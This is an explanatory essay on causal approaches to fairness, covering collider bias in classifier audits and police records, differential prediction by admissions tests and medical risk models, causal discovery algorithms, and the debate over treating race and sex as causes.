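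Bhadane and colleagues reached the same conclusion about 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction "cum laude" to 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women. Unlike at Berkeley, the difference remains within academic fields. An analyst who assumes that no hidden factor affects both field and distinction would therefore conclude that the process was unfair, but if such a factor is possible, the data are not enough to determine whether it was.

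### Which variables an auditor should hold fixed

Audits of trained models face the same problem. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) considers an agency that can query a company's model but cannot see its training data. An obvious test is to change only a person's race in the inputs and see whether the prediction changes.

In one example, a model predicts salaries for six people with the same education. Two white people and one black person live in suburb A, and the model predicts that they earn more than 50,000. One white person and two black people live in suburb B, and it predicts that they earn less. Changing anyone's race doesn't change their predicted salary, so the model passes the check. But the model predicts a high salary for two-thirds of the white people and only one-third of the black people. The suburb is an effect of both race and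 salary, not a cause of salary, and holding it fixed hides this difference.

Xu and colleagues prove which variables an auditor should hold fixed to measure the direct effect of A on Y. If the data include every common cause of the variables, then

P(y | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(y | A = a, other direct causes of Y)

where "do" means setting a variable by intervention and X contains all the other variables. Two further results make the rule more practical. It still works when some common causes are hidden, as long as the auditor knows and holds fixed all the direct causes of Y. Adding indirect causes does no harm, which helps when an auditor cannot tell which causes are direct. Effects of the outcome must stay out.

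A variable can also seem to cause the outcome when the two only share a hidden cause. One of the paper's graphs contains such a variable, and holding it fixed opens a path between A and Y. The initial music score is another example. For Berkeley, the rule would require holding both the department and the hidden factor fixed, which is impossible if the hidden factor was never recorded.

To apply the rule to a model, Xu and colleagues average its predictions over the variables that are not causes of the outcome, here written C, while holding the causes B fixed:

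P(ŷ | a, b) = Σ P(ŷ | a, b, c) × P(c), where the sum runs over all values c

The weights P(c) might come from a census. In five simulated datasets of 50,000 records each, the average error in the estimated direct effect was between 0.143 and 0.154 with the collider included and between 0.066 and 0.074 without it.

They also used American census records of 46,447 people and added an artificial suburb variable that depended on race and salary. Including it raised the accuracy of four kinds of classifier from about 81% to about 90%, so a company would have a strong incentive to use it. The next table compares the two audits when the agency tests 1% of the records. Recall is the share of unfair cases that an audit finds, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are unfair.

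| Classifier | Recall, changing race only | Recall, averaging | Precision, changing race only | Precision, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.3% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 98.8% |
| Support vector machine | 74.1% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | 57.7% | 65.2% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Neural network | 67.9% | 69.2% | 82.8% | 97.2% |

Averaging was better in every comparison, though it barely improved recall for the neural network. Models with similar accuracy also differed greatly in fairness. The random forest treated 1.07% of the fair cases unfairly, compared with 39.37% for the support vector machine.

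However, the formula weights the suburbs the same way for both races, even though where people live depends on race. In the example with six people, the prediction depends only on the suburb, so this averaging gives both races the same result, and the audit again finds no discrimination. To recover the difference between two-thirds and one-third, the auditor would have to weight the suburbs separately for each race. The experiments do not expose this problem because the classifiers' predictions also depended directly on race. Since Xu and colleagues constructed the collider themselves, the results do not show how often real audits encounter one.

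### The dispute over police records

Conditioning on a collider is hard to avoid with police records, because the police record only the people they stop. A prominent study of recorded stops and arrests in the United States found some racial bias in the use of sub-lethal force but none in lethal force. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Prominent Claims that Policing is Not Racially Biased Rest on Flawed Science*, the study did not account for racial bias in the decision to detain people.

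*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) develops this objection mathematically. If officers discriminate when they choose whom to investigate, estimates from their records are biased, and researchers cannot calculate many of the quantities they want without strong, untestable assumptions. Being stopped is a collider because it depends on both a person's race and their behaviour. If officers stop minority civilians for minor matters and white civilians only for serious ones, the white people in the records will have behaved worse on average. Equal rates of force would then mean that officers treat minority civilians more harshly for the same behaviour.

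Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reply to critics, including Johann Gaebler and colleagues, in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They address a condition called subset ignorability, which requires that among people in the records with the same recorded circumstances, race is unrelated to how much force each person would meet if treated as a member of a given race. They prove that this condition can hold only if the bias from selecting stopped people and the bias from omitted variables cancel exactly, and they object to it for that reason.

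The note *bias both ways* accepts the warning about colliders but describes the condition more as a boundary than as an isolated special case. Beyond that boundary, the records can exaggerate one type of discrimination.

Suppose officers consider the behavior of half of white civilians and half of minority civilians serious, and the behavior of the rest minor. Among those stopped, officers use force on 30% of white civilians in serious cases and 10% in minor ones. For minority civilians, both rates are 10 percentage points higher. Officers stop 20% of white civilians in serious cases and 10% in minor ones, so they use force in 23.3% of the recorded stops of white civilians.

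| Minority civilians stopped, serious cases | Minority civilians stopped, minor cases | Force in their records | Gap in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 30.0% | 6.7 points |
| 40% | 20% | 33.3% | 10 points |
| 80% | 20% | 36.0% | 12.7 points |

In every row, officers stop minority civilians at least twice as often as white civilians for the same behaviour, and the true difference in force at equal behaviour is 10 points. The recorded gap is too small in the first row, where officers stop many minority civilians for minor matters, and too large in the last row, where the extra stops are mostly for serious behaviour. In the middle row, officers stop minority civilians twice as often as white civilians for both minor and serious behaviour, so the mix of cases is the same for both groups and the recorded gap is correct.

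The records alone do not show which row applies, because they leave out everyone the police saw but did not stop. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. As their *Corrigendum* explains, this calculation requires a value for the severity of racial bias in stop decisions, which they obtained from a separate analysis.

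## Evidence from admissions tests and medical records

The music degree example is hypothetical, so we can't learn from it whether real tests distort people's scores in the same way. The closest real counterpart is a college admissions test. American students take the SAT or the ACT, and colleges use the scores to predict how well applicants will do. Here gender or race is the attribute A, the test score is the input X, and the first-year college grade is the outcome Y.

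### Cleary's rule

Educational testing specialists used a version of the conditional check decades before anyone described the music degree example. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) calls a test biased for a group if its predictions show "consistent nonzero errors" for the group's members. Later researchers usually cite the journal version (Cleary, 1968).

To apply the rule, an analyst fits a single regression line that predicts all students' grades from their test scores. The analyst then subtracts each student's predicted grade from the actual grade and averages the differences within each group. A positive average means the line under-predicts the group's grades, and a negative average means it over-predicts them. If grades are independent of group among students with the same score (Y ⊥ A | X), and the relationship between scores and grades is a straight line, every group's average is zero.

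By Cleary's rule, the initial test in the linear music degree is biased against women, because the common line under-predicts their final scores by 0.4 on average.

Analysts also compare the groups' separate regression lines, because average errors can miss some differences. In the earlier example of a test with a reliability of 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, the average error is zero for both groups, but the regression line is steeper for men.

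Cleary compared the regression lines predicting college grades from SAT scores for black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. The lines did not differ significantly at the two colleges in the east. At the third, in the southwest, a single line fitted to both groups over-predicted black students' grades, so Cleary concluded that the test was slightly biased in their favour.

### Women's grades

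The College Board, which runs the SAT, has applied the same method on a much larger scale. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, studied 223,858 students who started at 171 American colleges in 2017. The women's average SAT score was 50 points lower than the men's (1165 compared with 1215, out of 1600), but their average first-year grade was 0.20 points higher. Subtracting the average errors from the actual grades gives the average predictions:

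| Predictors | Average prediction, men | Average prediction, women | Under-prediction of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 3.07 | 2.99 | 0.12 |
| High-school grades | 2.99 | 3.05 | 0.06 |
| SAT and high-school grades | 3.02 | 3.02 | 0.09 |
| Actual first-year grade | 2.91 | 3.11 | |

A model that uses only the SAT predicts that men will do slightly better than women, but women actually do better. Introduced total variation would not reveal this problem, because its value of 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12 suggests that the model has reduced a disparity.

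Older research found the same pattern. In *Sex-specific differential prediction of college admission tests*, Fischer, Schult and Hell (2013) combined 130 samples with 493,048 students. On a four-point scale, women's college grades were 0.24 points higher than those of men with the same test result. The difference was smaller when the prediction also used earlier grades, and smaller for graduate admissions tests than for undergraduate ones. They found no sign that the difference had disappeared over time.

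Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Marini and colleagues call the errors minor because, with both predictors, almost every group's average error is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. According to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, one review found such differences in both SAT and ACT predictions "troubling". An error of 0.12 grade points is small for one student, but it affects women as a group and always in the same direction. A college that applies a cut-off to such predictions will turn away some women who would have earned higher grades than men it accepts.

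Unlike the outcome in the music degree example, college grades in these data are not independent of gender. Women earn higher grades than men, so a label check would find a gap. At least one path must connect gender to grades, but it may not involve the test.

The records also cover only students who enrolled. Men scored 50 points higher than women on average in the college sample, but 20 points higher among all 2017 high-school graduates who took the SAT. The gap is probably larger in the college sample partly because colleges also consider high-school grades, which are higher for women, so a woman can get in with a lower test score. As with the entrance exam, looking only at admitted students can change the difference between women and men with equal scores.

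### Why women do better than their scores predict

The campaign group FairTest blames the test. Its executive director, Bob Schaeffer, told the news organisation The 19th (2022) that young women earn higher grades than young men in the same college courses despite scoring lower on the SAT. On this view, the graph contains the arrow A → X, as in the music degree.

Other explanations do not assume a flaw in the test. Women may choose courses with easier marking, which gives the path A → courses → Y. They may also be more conscientious on average, which helps with coursework but not much with a test that lasts a few hours. This gives the path A → conscientiousness → Y. Both paths stay open when the test score is held fixed, so the test fails Cleary's rule even if it measures everyone's ability equally well.

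*Why Women Perform Better in College Than Admission Scores Would Predict* (Keiser, Sackett and colleagues, 2016) tested these explanations. Its first study used ACT scores to predict students' results in one large course, separating exam and quiz marks from points for discussion and extra credit. The scores under-predicted women's discussion and extra-credit points, which depend more on effort, but not their exam and quiz marks.

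This is the best evidence against the arrow A → X for gender. If the ACT gave women lower scores than equally able men, women should have done better than predicted on the exams too. But the result comes from a single course. College exams may also resemble admissions tests closely enough to share any bias against women, and comparing the two would not reveal a shared bias.

Fradera (2016), in *Why do women do so much better at university*, reports that among about 2,000 students at one university, allowing for conscientiousness removed 20% of women's unexpected advantage in grades. In a second study, which used records of nearly 400,000 students, men tended to take courses with stricter marking and stronger classmates, but this explained no more than 9% of the advantage. Even if the two effects do not overlap, more than 70% remains unexplained.

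Other research supports a role for personality. Noftle, Kling and Robins (2012), in *Why Do Standardized Tests Underpredict Women’s Academic Performance*, found in three samples that conscientiousness accounts for part of the underprediction. *Personality Aspects and the Underprediction of Women’s Academic Performance*, based on 5,400 students, also concludes that omitting personality traits from the model contributes to the bias in its predictions.

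The dissertation *Once Upon a Time in the Test* suggests that women may approach academic tasks more holistically, which lowers their scores on admissions tests but helps them in their college courses. Gender would then influence both scores and grades through this approach. Whether to call such a test biased depends on whether the test should measure that approach.

The explanation affects the choice of remedy. Adding gender to the model would correct women's average prediction whatever the cause. In the linear music degree, it also corrects each woman's prediction. If the cause is conscientiousness, however, gender is only a proxy for it, so predictions would be too high for careless women and too low for careful men.

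Measuring conscientiousness directly would be better, but Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2019) note in *Gender-based differential prediction by curriculum samples for college admissions* that such traits are hard to measure when admission is at stake. They examine an alternative in which applicants do a sample of the coursework, so that the test captures some of the same habits as the grades.

### Over-prediction for some racial minorities

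The errors are in the opposite direction for black and Hispanic students. The table shows the average actual grade minus the average predicted grade in Marini and colleagues' data.

| Group | SAT | High-school grades | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| White | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

By Cleary's rule, the SAT is slightly biased in favour of black and Hispanic students. The test may still measure their ability incorrectly, because a group's grades can fall short of its test scores for other reasons. Marini and colleagues mention the quality of early schooling, how well students adjust to college, and how strictly different courses are marked. If such disadvantages lower black students' college grades enough, they can hide a bias in the test against those students.

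Random error in tests can also cause over-prediction, even without any of these disadvantages. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, distinguish two ways a test can treat groups equally. Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their group (X ⊥ A | M). Prediction invariance means that the same regression line predicts later performance in every group. Roger Millsap showed in the 1990s that an imperfect test generally can't have both properties if the groups differ in average ability.

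Let M be academic preparation, which unequal schooling can lower in one group. The graph from group A to grades Y is A → M → Y, with another arrow from M to the score X. There is no arrow from A to X, so measurement is invariant. Because X measures M imperfectly, holding X fixed does not block the path A → M → Y, and grades still depend on group among students with the same score.

Suppose preparation has a standard deviation of 1 within each group but is one point lower on average in the disadvantaged group. The test has a reliability of 0.8 in both, and grades equal preparation plus random noise. If everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate of a student's preparation is

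0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average

At any score, the disadvantaged group's later grades are 0.2 points lower on average. High scores are rarer in that group, so a high score there is more likely to be partly due to good luck.

Now suppose the test also lowers every score in the disadvantaged group by b points. Those scores then understate true preparation, and the difference in grades at equal scores becomes 0.8b − 0.2.

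| Penalty b in the test | Disadvantaged group's grades at equal scores | Verdict by Cleary's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 lower | Biased in the group's favour |
| 0.10 | 0.12 lower | Biased in the group's favour |
| 0.25 | Equal | Unbiased |
| 0.50 | 0.20 higher | Biased against the group |

The rule is wrong in the first three rows. It classes a fair test and one with a small penalty as showing favouritism, and it classes a test that takes a quarter of a point off everyone in the group as fair. The music degree avoids this problem because women and men have the same average aptitude, so the difference at equal scores is 0.8b, which is zero only if there is no penalty.

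A more reliable test leaves less room for this kind of error. With a reliability of 0.95, a penalty of only about 0.05 would make the grades equal. So if a highly reliable test has a large penalty that Cleary's rule doesn't detect, something else must be lowering the group's grades.

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that fairness in admissions requires strict invariance of measurement. Strict invariance also requires the same amount of random error in every group, so it would rule out a music test that is less reliable for women.

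### Measuring both kinds of invariance

Researchers rarely check measurement and prediction in the same data. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) did so in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, using College Board data on students who enrolled at 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. They assumed that one general ability underlies the SAT's reading, maths and writing sections, and compared the groups' section scores at the same level of that ability.

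| Difference from white students | Black students | Hispanic students |
|---|---|---|
| Maths score at equal general ability (standard deviations) | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Writing score at equal general ability (standard deviations) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| College grade at equal observed scores (grade points) | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| College grade at equal general ability (grade points) | −0.17 | −0.09 |

Black students' maths scores were lower than those of white students with the same estimated ability, and their college grades were lower than their observed scores predicted. An analyst who used only Cleary's rule would have missed the first result. Allowing for random error in the scores reduces the over-prediction of black students' grades only from 0.19 to 0.17.

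The maths result gives some support to an arrow from race to the score, but it does not show that the test is at fault. The method must treat one section as fair, and Culpepper and colleagues chose reading. The difference of 0.35 therefore means black students' maths scores were low compared with their reading scores. Worse maths teaching could cause this even if the test measured maths perfectly. Culpepper and colleagues also mention stereotype threat, in which fear of confirming a negative stereotype lowers performance. In that case, the score would understate what the student can do.

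The second row of the penalty table shows that measurement invariance and prediction invariance can both fail. Culpepper and colleagues, however, describe Millsap's result as if a failure of measurement invariance guaranteed prediction invariance when the groups differ in average ability.

### Studies since the return of test requirements

Nearly all American colleges that still required test scores made them optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some have since restored the requirement. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) report that eight of the 12 highly selective "Ivy-Plus" colleges had announced a return to required tests. They analysed 14,620 students who started at several of these colleges between 2017 and 2023, so their data come mostly from before the change.

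Friedman and colleagues used essentially the same test for bias as Cleary. They compared the first-year grades of students with the same score, after allowing for high-school grades and other characteristics. Students from less advantaged high schools earned grades 0.03 points lower than other students with the same score, a difference that could be due to chance. Students from under-represented racial and ethnic groups earned grades 0.11 points lower. They conclude that the scores are not biased against disadvantaged students.

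The evidence shows that these colleges would not improve their predictions by assuming that disadvantaged students will do better than their scores suggest. It is weaker evidence that the scores measure preparation equally well, for the reasons Millsap gave. Friedman and colleagues also controlled for gender but did not test whether the scores under-predict women's grades.

Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) likewise found that scores predicted first-year grades equally well across income and other groups at one elite college. When scores were optional, high-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds submitted them too rarely. Submitting them would have raised these applicants' chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%, partly because the college judged scores in light of each applicant's background. Judging scores this way resembles giving a model information about A, although a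 college may consider an applicant's income or school more freely than race or sex.

Test scores matter less at some other colleges. Joyce, Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* that high-school grades were four to six times as predictive as SAT scores of graduation within six years. Forecasts for 2020 to 2024 that used only high-school grades were almost as accurate as those that also used test scores. Such a university could therefore drop the test with little loss of accuracy.

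However, dropping the test would not remove every group's errors. In Marini and colleagues' data, using high-school grades alone instead of both predictors reduces the under-prediction of women from 0.09 to 0.06 but increases the over-prediction of black students from 0.10 to 0.18.

In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, a report for the organisation behind the ACT, Sanchez (2025) found that traditional logistic regression tended to do better on measures of fairness than a machine-learning model designed to be fair. Leaving race out of the models did not introduce notable bias, as one would expect if students of different races with the same model inputs go on to get similar grades.

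Recent evidence about gender is scarcer. The College Board's research list, *SAT Validity*, includes several studies of the digital SAT. The pilot study reports that scores predict college performance in the subgroups it examined, but a test can predict well within each group and still under-predict one group's average performance. The only report on the list devoted to differences in prediction between groups is Marini and colleagues' study of students who took the earlier paper version.

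### Family history and colorectal cancer

Medical records can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Doctors ask patients whether relatives have had cancer, because a family history indicates higher risk and often leads to earlier screening. Earlier research found that white patients' family histories are better known and better documented. If a black patient's record shows no family history, the patient may not know of one or the doctor may not have asked.

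In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied how this affects predictions of colorectal cancer. They used the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited people in 12 southeastern American states, mainly through community health centres. Their sample contained 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had the disease; 69% were black and 31% white. The outcome was a diagnosis of colorectal cancer, or death from it, within ten years.

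| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Black participants reported a family history of the disease less often, although they developed it more often. Zink and colleagues take this as a sign that the survey recorded Black participants' family histories less reliably.

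They then compared two models that both used age, sex, family history, screening history and habits such as smoking. The second also included race, both as a predictor in its own right and as an adjustment to the weight of family history. In the model without race, people who reported a family history had 1.26 times the odds of developing cancer of those who did not. In the model with race, this ratio was 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for black participants, for whom a reported family history was almost uninformative. Among people with no reported history, black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

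Adding race improved the ranking of patients only slightly. Among black participants, the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a person who developed cancer than to one who stayed cancer-free rose from 0.608 to 0.611, and it hardly changed among white participants. Adding race affected the predicted risks more. The model without race under-predicted risk for black participants and over-predicted it for white participants, and adding race reduced both errors.

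This would change who gets screened. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the first model and 74.4% under the second. Zink and colleagues also found a higher share of black participants under the second model in the top quarter, tenth and hundredth.

The graph has an arrow from race to the recorded family history, like the arrow from gender to the initial music score, but race is also connected to the outcome. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher cancer rates to several factors, including unequal screening, access to care and environmental conditions. An accurate model should therefore predict different average risks for the two groups after adjusting for age, unlike in the music degree example.

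Poor recording is probably not the main reason race improved the model. Suppose black participants had a family history as often as white participants reported one (8.4%), and the survey missed the difference. Then about 2.7% of black participants with no reported history would actually have one. If a family history multiplies the risk by 1.8, these missed cases would raise this group's average risk by only about 2%, far less than the 38% higher odds in the model.

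Missed cases would also lower the odds ratio for a reported history from 1.80 to only about 1.76, so they cannot explain an estimate of 1.02. Incorrect reports of a family history could explain more of the reduction, as could other differences between the groups. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.34.

Zink and colleagues repeated the analysis with other definitions of family history and cancer, and with controls for education, income and insurance. They still conclude that under-reporting is an important contributor. Their results are evidence that leaving out race can make a model underestimate black patients' risk. They are weaker evidence that poor recording is the main cause. Only 5.9% of black participants reported a family history, so most of the change in who counts as high-risk must come from the general effect of race.

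### The case against race adjustment

Many doctors and researchers want to remove race from medical formulas, and their best-known example is the estimate of kidney function. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the standard adjustment raised black patients' estimates by about 16%, on the theory that they have more muscle and therefore more creatinine. This made their kidneys seem healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

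Like the gender correction in the music degree, the kidney adjustment gives the same measurement a different meaning in each group. Suppose a clinic refers patients whose estimated kidney function is below 20. A black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get an adjusted estimate of about 21 and miss the referral. If the theory about muscle mass is wrong, or does not apply to this patient, the missed referral is an error caused by the adjustment.

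Other objections to using race as a predictor do not depend on one formula. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor et al., 2023) describes concerns that models that include race judge individuals by the average of their racial group. Race is a social category whose relationship with health reflects racism and inequality, but using it as a predictor may encourage people to treat it as a biological cause. Developers, however, worry that removing race will make predictions less accurate for everyone, especially minority patients whose prognosis differs from the majority's.

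Adding race to a model's inputs does not help when the outcome it predicts is biased. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes an algorithm for identifying patients with complex medical needs that measured illness by use of health care. It underestimated black patients' needs, and some appeared ineligible for extra services despite being in worse health. A model that included race would predict use of health care more accurately but still underestimate black patients' illness, just as the music model reproduces the bias of unfair final examiners.

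Zink and colleagues accept that race adjustment can fail for this reason, and that it can also worsen predictions if the model fits chance patterns in the data. They see adjustment as a way to deal with flaws in existing records, and they call for better data for all patients. More complete family histories would reduce the need to adjust for poor recording, but the model would still miss the other causes of black patients' higher risk unless the data included them too.

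## What the graph assumes and what data cannot settle

Chiappa and Isaac start with the music-degree graph and derive the pattern in the data. A real college has to start with its records and work back to a graph. Chiappa and Isaac acknowledge that they do not discuss how hard it is to make reasonable assumptions about a graph's structure.

### Reading a collider from the records

Suppose the college has recorded only gender (A), the initial score (X) and the final score (Y). Several algorithms search for causal graphs that fit such records. One of the best known is PC, which takes its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. On these records it works as follows:

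1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Delete the line between two variables if they are independent, either overall or at equal values of another variable. Gender and the final score are independent overall, so their line disappears. The lines A — X and X — Y remain.
3. Find any two variables that have no line between them but share a neighbour. If they were independent without conditioning on that neighbour, point both lines at it.

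The third step gives A → X ← Y. In the records, gender (A) and the final score (Y) are unrelated overall but related among students with the same initial score (X). If X were the middle of a chain or a fork, the reverse would be true.

PC is reliable only if the recorded variables have no hidden common causes. Here it would produce a graph in which the final score influences the initial score, which is impossible because the final test comes later. A related algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), allows for hidden common causes. Its arrowheads at X, the initial score, mean only that X causes neither gender nor the final score. The final score could then cause the initial score, or the two could share a hidden cause. The order of the tests rules out the first possibility, so the scores must share a cause that the college has not recorded, which in the example is aptitude.

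The same records support leaving out the example's arrows from gender to aptitude, from gender to the final score, and from the initial score to the final score. Any one of these arrows would normally make men's and women's final scores differ.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions that connect causal graphs to data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) summarises both. The first, the causal Markov condition, is that each variable is independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes. The second, faithfulness, rules out effects that happen to cancel each other out.

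The college also needs enough data, because the algorithm treats a difference it cannot detect as no difference. In the yes-or-no version, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass the initial test. With 400 men and 400 women and a 5% significance level, PC has only a 29% chance of detecting this difference. If PC misses the difference, it deletes the line between gender and the initial score, and the test looks fair. With the same records, comparing the final results of men and women who failed the initial test would reveal the bias about 86% of the time. A sample of this size could also easily miss a real gap of several percentage points in final pass rates.

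Finally, the records must not leave out students because of their scores. If the college has final scores only for students it admitted based on the initial test, gender and the final score are related both overall and among students with the same initial score. PC then keeps all three lines and cannot determine the direction of any of them.

### Biased marking or earlier lessons

Even with perfect data, the arrow from gender to the initial score can have more than one meaning. Suppose the first examiners are fair, but boys have had more music lessons before the degree, and the degree then teaches everyone what they missed. With L for the effect of earlier lessons, the equations are

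L = 0.5A
X = M + L
Y = M

Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = 0.5A + M, as in the original example. The records are identical, and a model that uses only the initial score again underpredicts women's final scores by 0.4 on average. But the initial score now correctly measures how well each student plays at the start of the degree.

The college could distinguish the two explanations by recording how many lessons each person has had. If lessons account for the whole gap, men and women with the same number of lessons will have the same average initial score. If the examiners are biased, a gap will remain.

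The right remedy depends on the explanation. Having students play behind a screen would remove biased marking but not a difference in lessons. Adding gender to the model corrects the averages in both cases, but lessons usually also vary within each gender. Suppose the variance within each gender is 0.25. A man of average aptitude whose lessons match the average for all students (L = 0) gets an initial score of 0. His final score will also be 0, but the model with gender predicts −0.4 because it corrects for the lessons of a typical man. A model with lessons as an input would predict X − L, which is exactly right for everyone and does not use gender.

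Whether the arrow is unfair is a separate question. Biased marking wrongs women at the first test, before anyone trains a model. If the gap comes from lessons, the men really do play better at the start, so the college could reply that it has misjudged nobody. That would be a good defence for choosing players for a concert next month, but not for awarding scholarships on predicted final scores, because the predictions are too low for women whatever the cause of the gap.

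The arrow is unfair if parents or schools denied girls lessons, even though the college is not to blame, but it may be fair if girls freely chose other activities. In that case, the dataset would contain no unfairness by Chiappa and Isaac's definition, but a model trained on it would still underpredict for women.

For some attributes, there may be no arrow between A and X. In an example from Chiappa and Isaac, education influences both religious participation and hiring, so religion and hiring are related even though the employer considers only education. If A were religion and education also improved the initial music score, A and X would be related without either affecting the other. The independence tests would give the same results as in the music degree example, and the predictions would again be too low for one group.

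### Equal final scores with a biased final test

Equal final scores do not prove that the final examiners are fair. Suppose women on the degree have, on average, half a point more aptitude than men, and the final examiners take half a point off women's scores. If the first examiners take off one and a half points, then

M = U − 0.25A
X = M + 0.75A = U + 0.5A
Y = M + 0.25A = U

where U is the part of aptitude that is unrelated to gender. The records again match the original example. Faithfulness rules out this case because the two effects on the final score cancel, but no test of these records could do so.

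A model with both inputs predicts X − 0.5A, which equals U. Its predictions match the final scores, so they are half a point lower for women than for men of equal aptitude. Whether the model is counterfactually fair depends on why women have more aptitude. If girls receive more encouragement, a woman would have had less aptitude if she had been a man, but the same prediction. If instead women of low aptitude enrol less often, her aptitude would have been the same and her prediction half a point higher. So the analyst has to decide what else changes when gender changes.

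### The debate on gender and race as causes

Some scholars think that this question has no good answer. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is wrong to detect discrimination by measuring a "treatment effect of race", as if one could change the race of otherwise identical people. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend causal models but set out the objection in four steps:

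1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat that person worse and the person's race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is possible to change race separately from the model's other variables. This requirement is called modularity.
3. Race is a social construction, made up partly of other attributes, so it is not possible to change it separately from them.
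4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The second step follows from how causal graphs work, since each arrow stands for a mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. Most of the dispute is about the third. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, defend it by comparing sex with religion. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or an effect of being Catholic. If "Catholic" and "Sunday Mass" were separate variables, a causal graph would allow every Catholic to attend a Saturday synagogue service instead, while "Catholic" kept the same meaning and the same other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider this absurd, and they think the link between men and maths is likewise part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of it.

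They also argue that these social facts explain why sex discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning. Earlobes would acquire one if society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths. An analyst who holds the choice of department fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex therefore sets aside some of the facts that make this effect objectionable. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that detecting discrimination requires both an account of the social practices that make up a category and a moral theory of how to treat people in it.

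Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by comparing accounts of race. If race does not exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If it is a product of history and power, it is hard to change one person's race while everything else stays the same. They think only the view of race as a biological trait allows such a change, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated. They also find the counterfactual comparison vague, because judging whether Nora, a Latina applicant, would have been admitted if she had not been Latina requires deciding which other facts about her would stay the same.

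Kusner and colleagues had already replied to the general objection in 2017. They treat an intervention on race or sex as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could do them all together. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications test one such intervention, a change in how employers perceive the applicant's race. In the best-known experiment, Mossé and colleagues report, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

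The music college could run the same kind of experiment by randomly assigning men's or women's names to recordings of the initial test. If the name changes the mark, the examiners are biased, and the college can establish this without imagining how a woman would have been marked if she were a man. If the name does not change the mark, earlier lessons become a more likely explanation. But the experiment would miss examiners who mark down pieces they associate with women, because the piece stays the same when the name changes.

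Kasirzadeh and Smart reject Kusner and colleagues' reply as a justification for convenient modelling assumptions, because people disagree about what race is and therefore about what it means to perceive it. Mossé and colleagues also think the problem remains when modellers replace race with perceived race. A name can change how an employer interprets the university or home town on the same résumé, so the employer's perception of race is hard to separate from their perception of the rest of the résumé. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common practice of measuring discrimination by the effect of perceived race.

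Mossé and colleagues' own solution is to describe race at two levels. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that it pecked at an object because the object was crimson or because it was red. Redness can be a cause even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. Similarly, a separate model can use race as a summary of more specific attributes, such as appearance, ancestry and name. The summary is useful if different ways of changing these attributes have similar effects, which is largely an empirical question.

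This answers the objection that race cannot be a cause, but it does not determine which changes count. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, and Mossé and colleagues say choosing between them requires a moral judgement.

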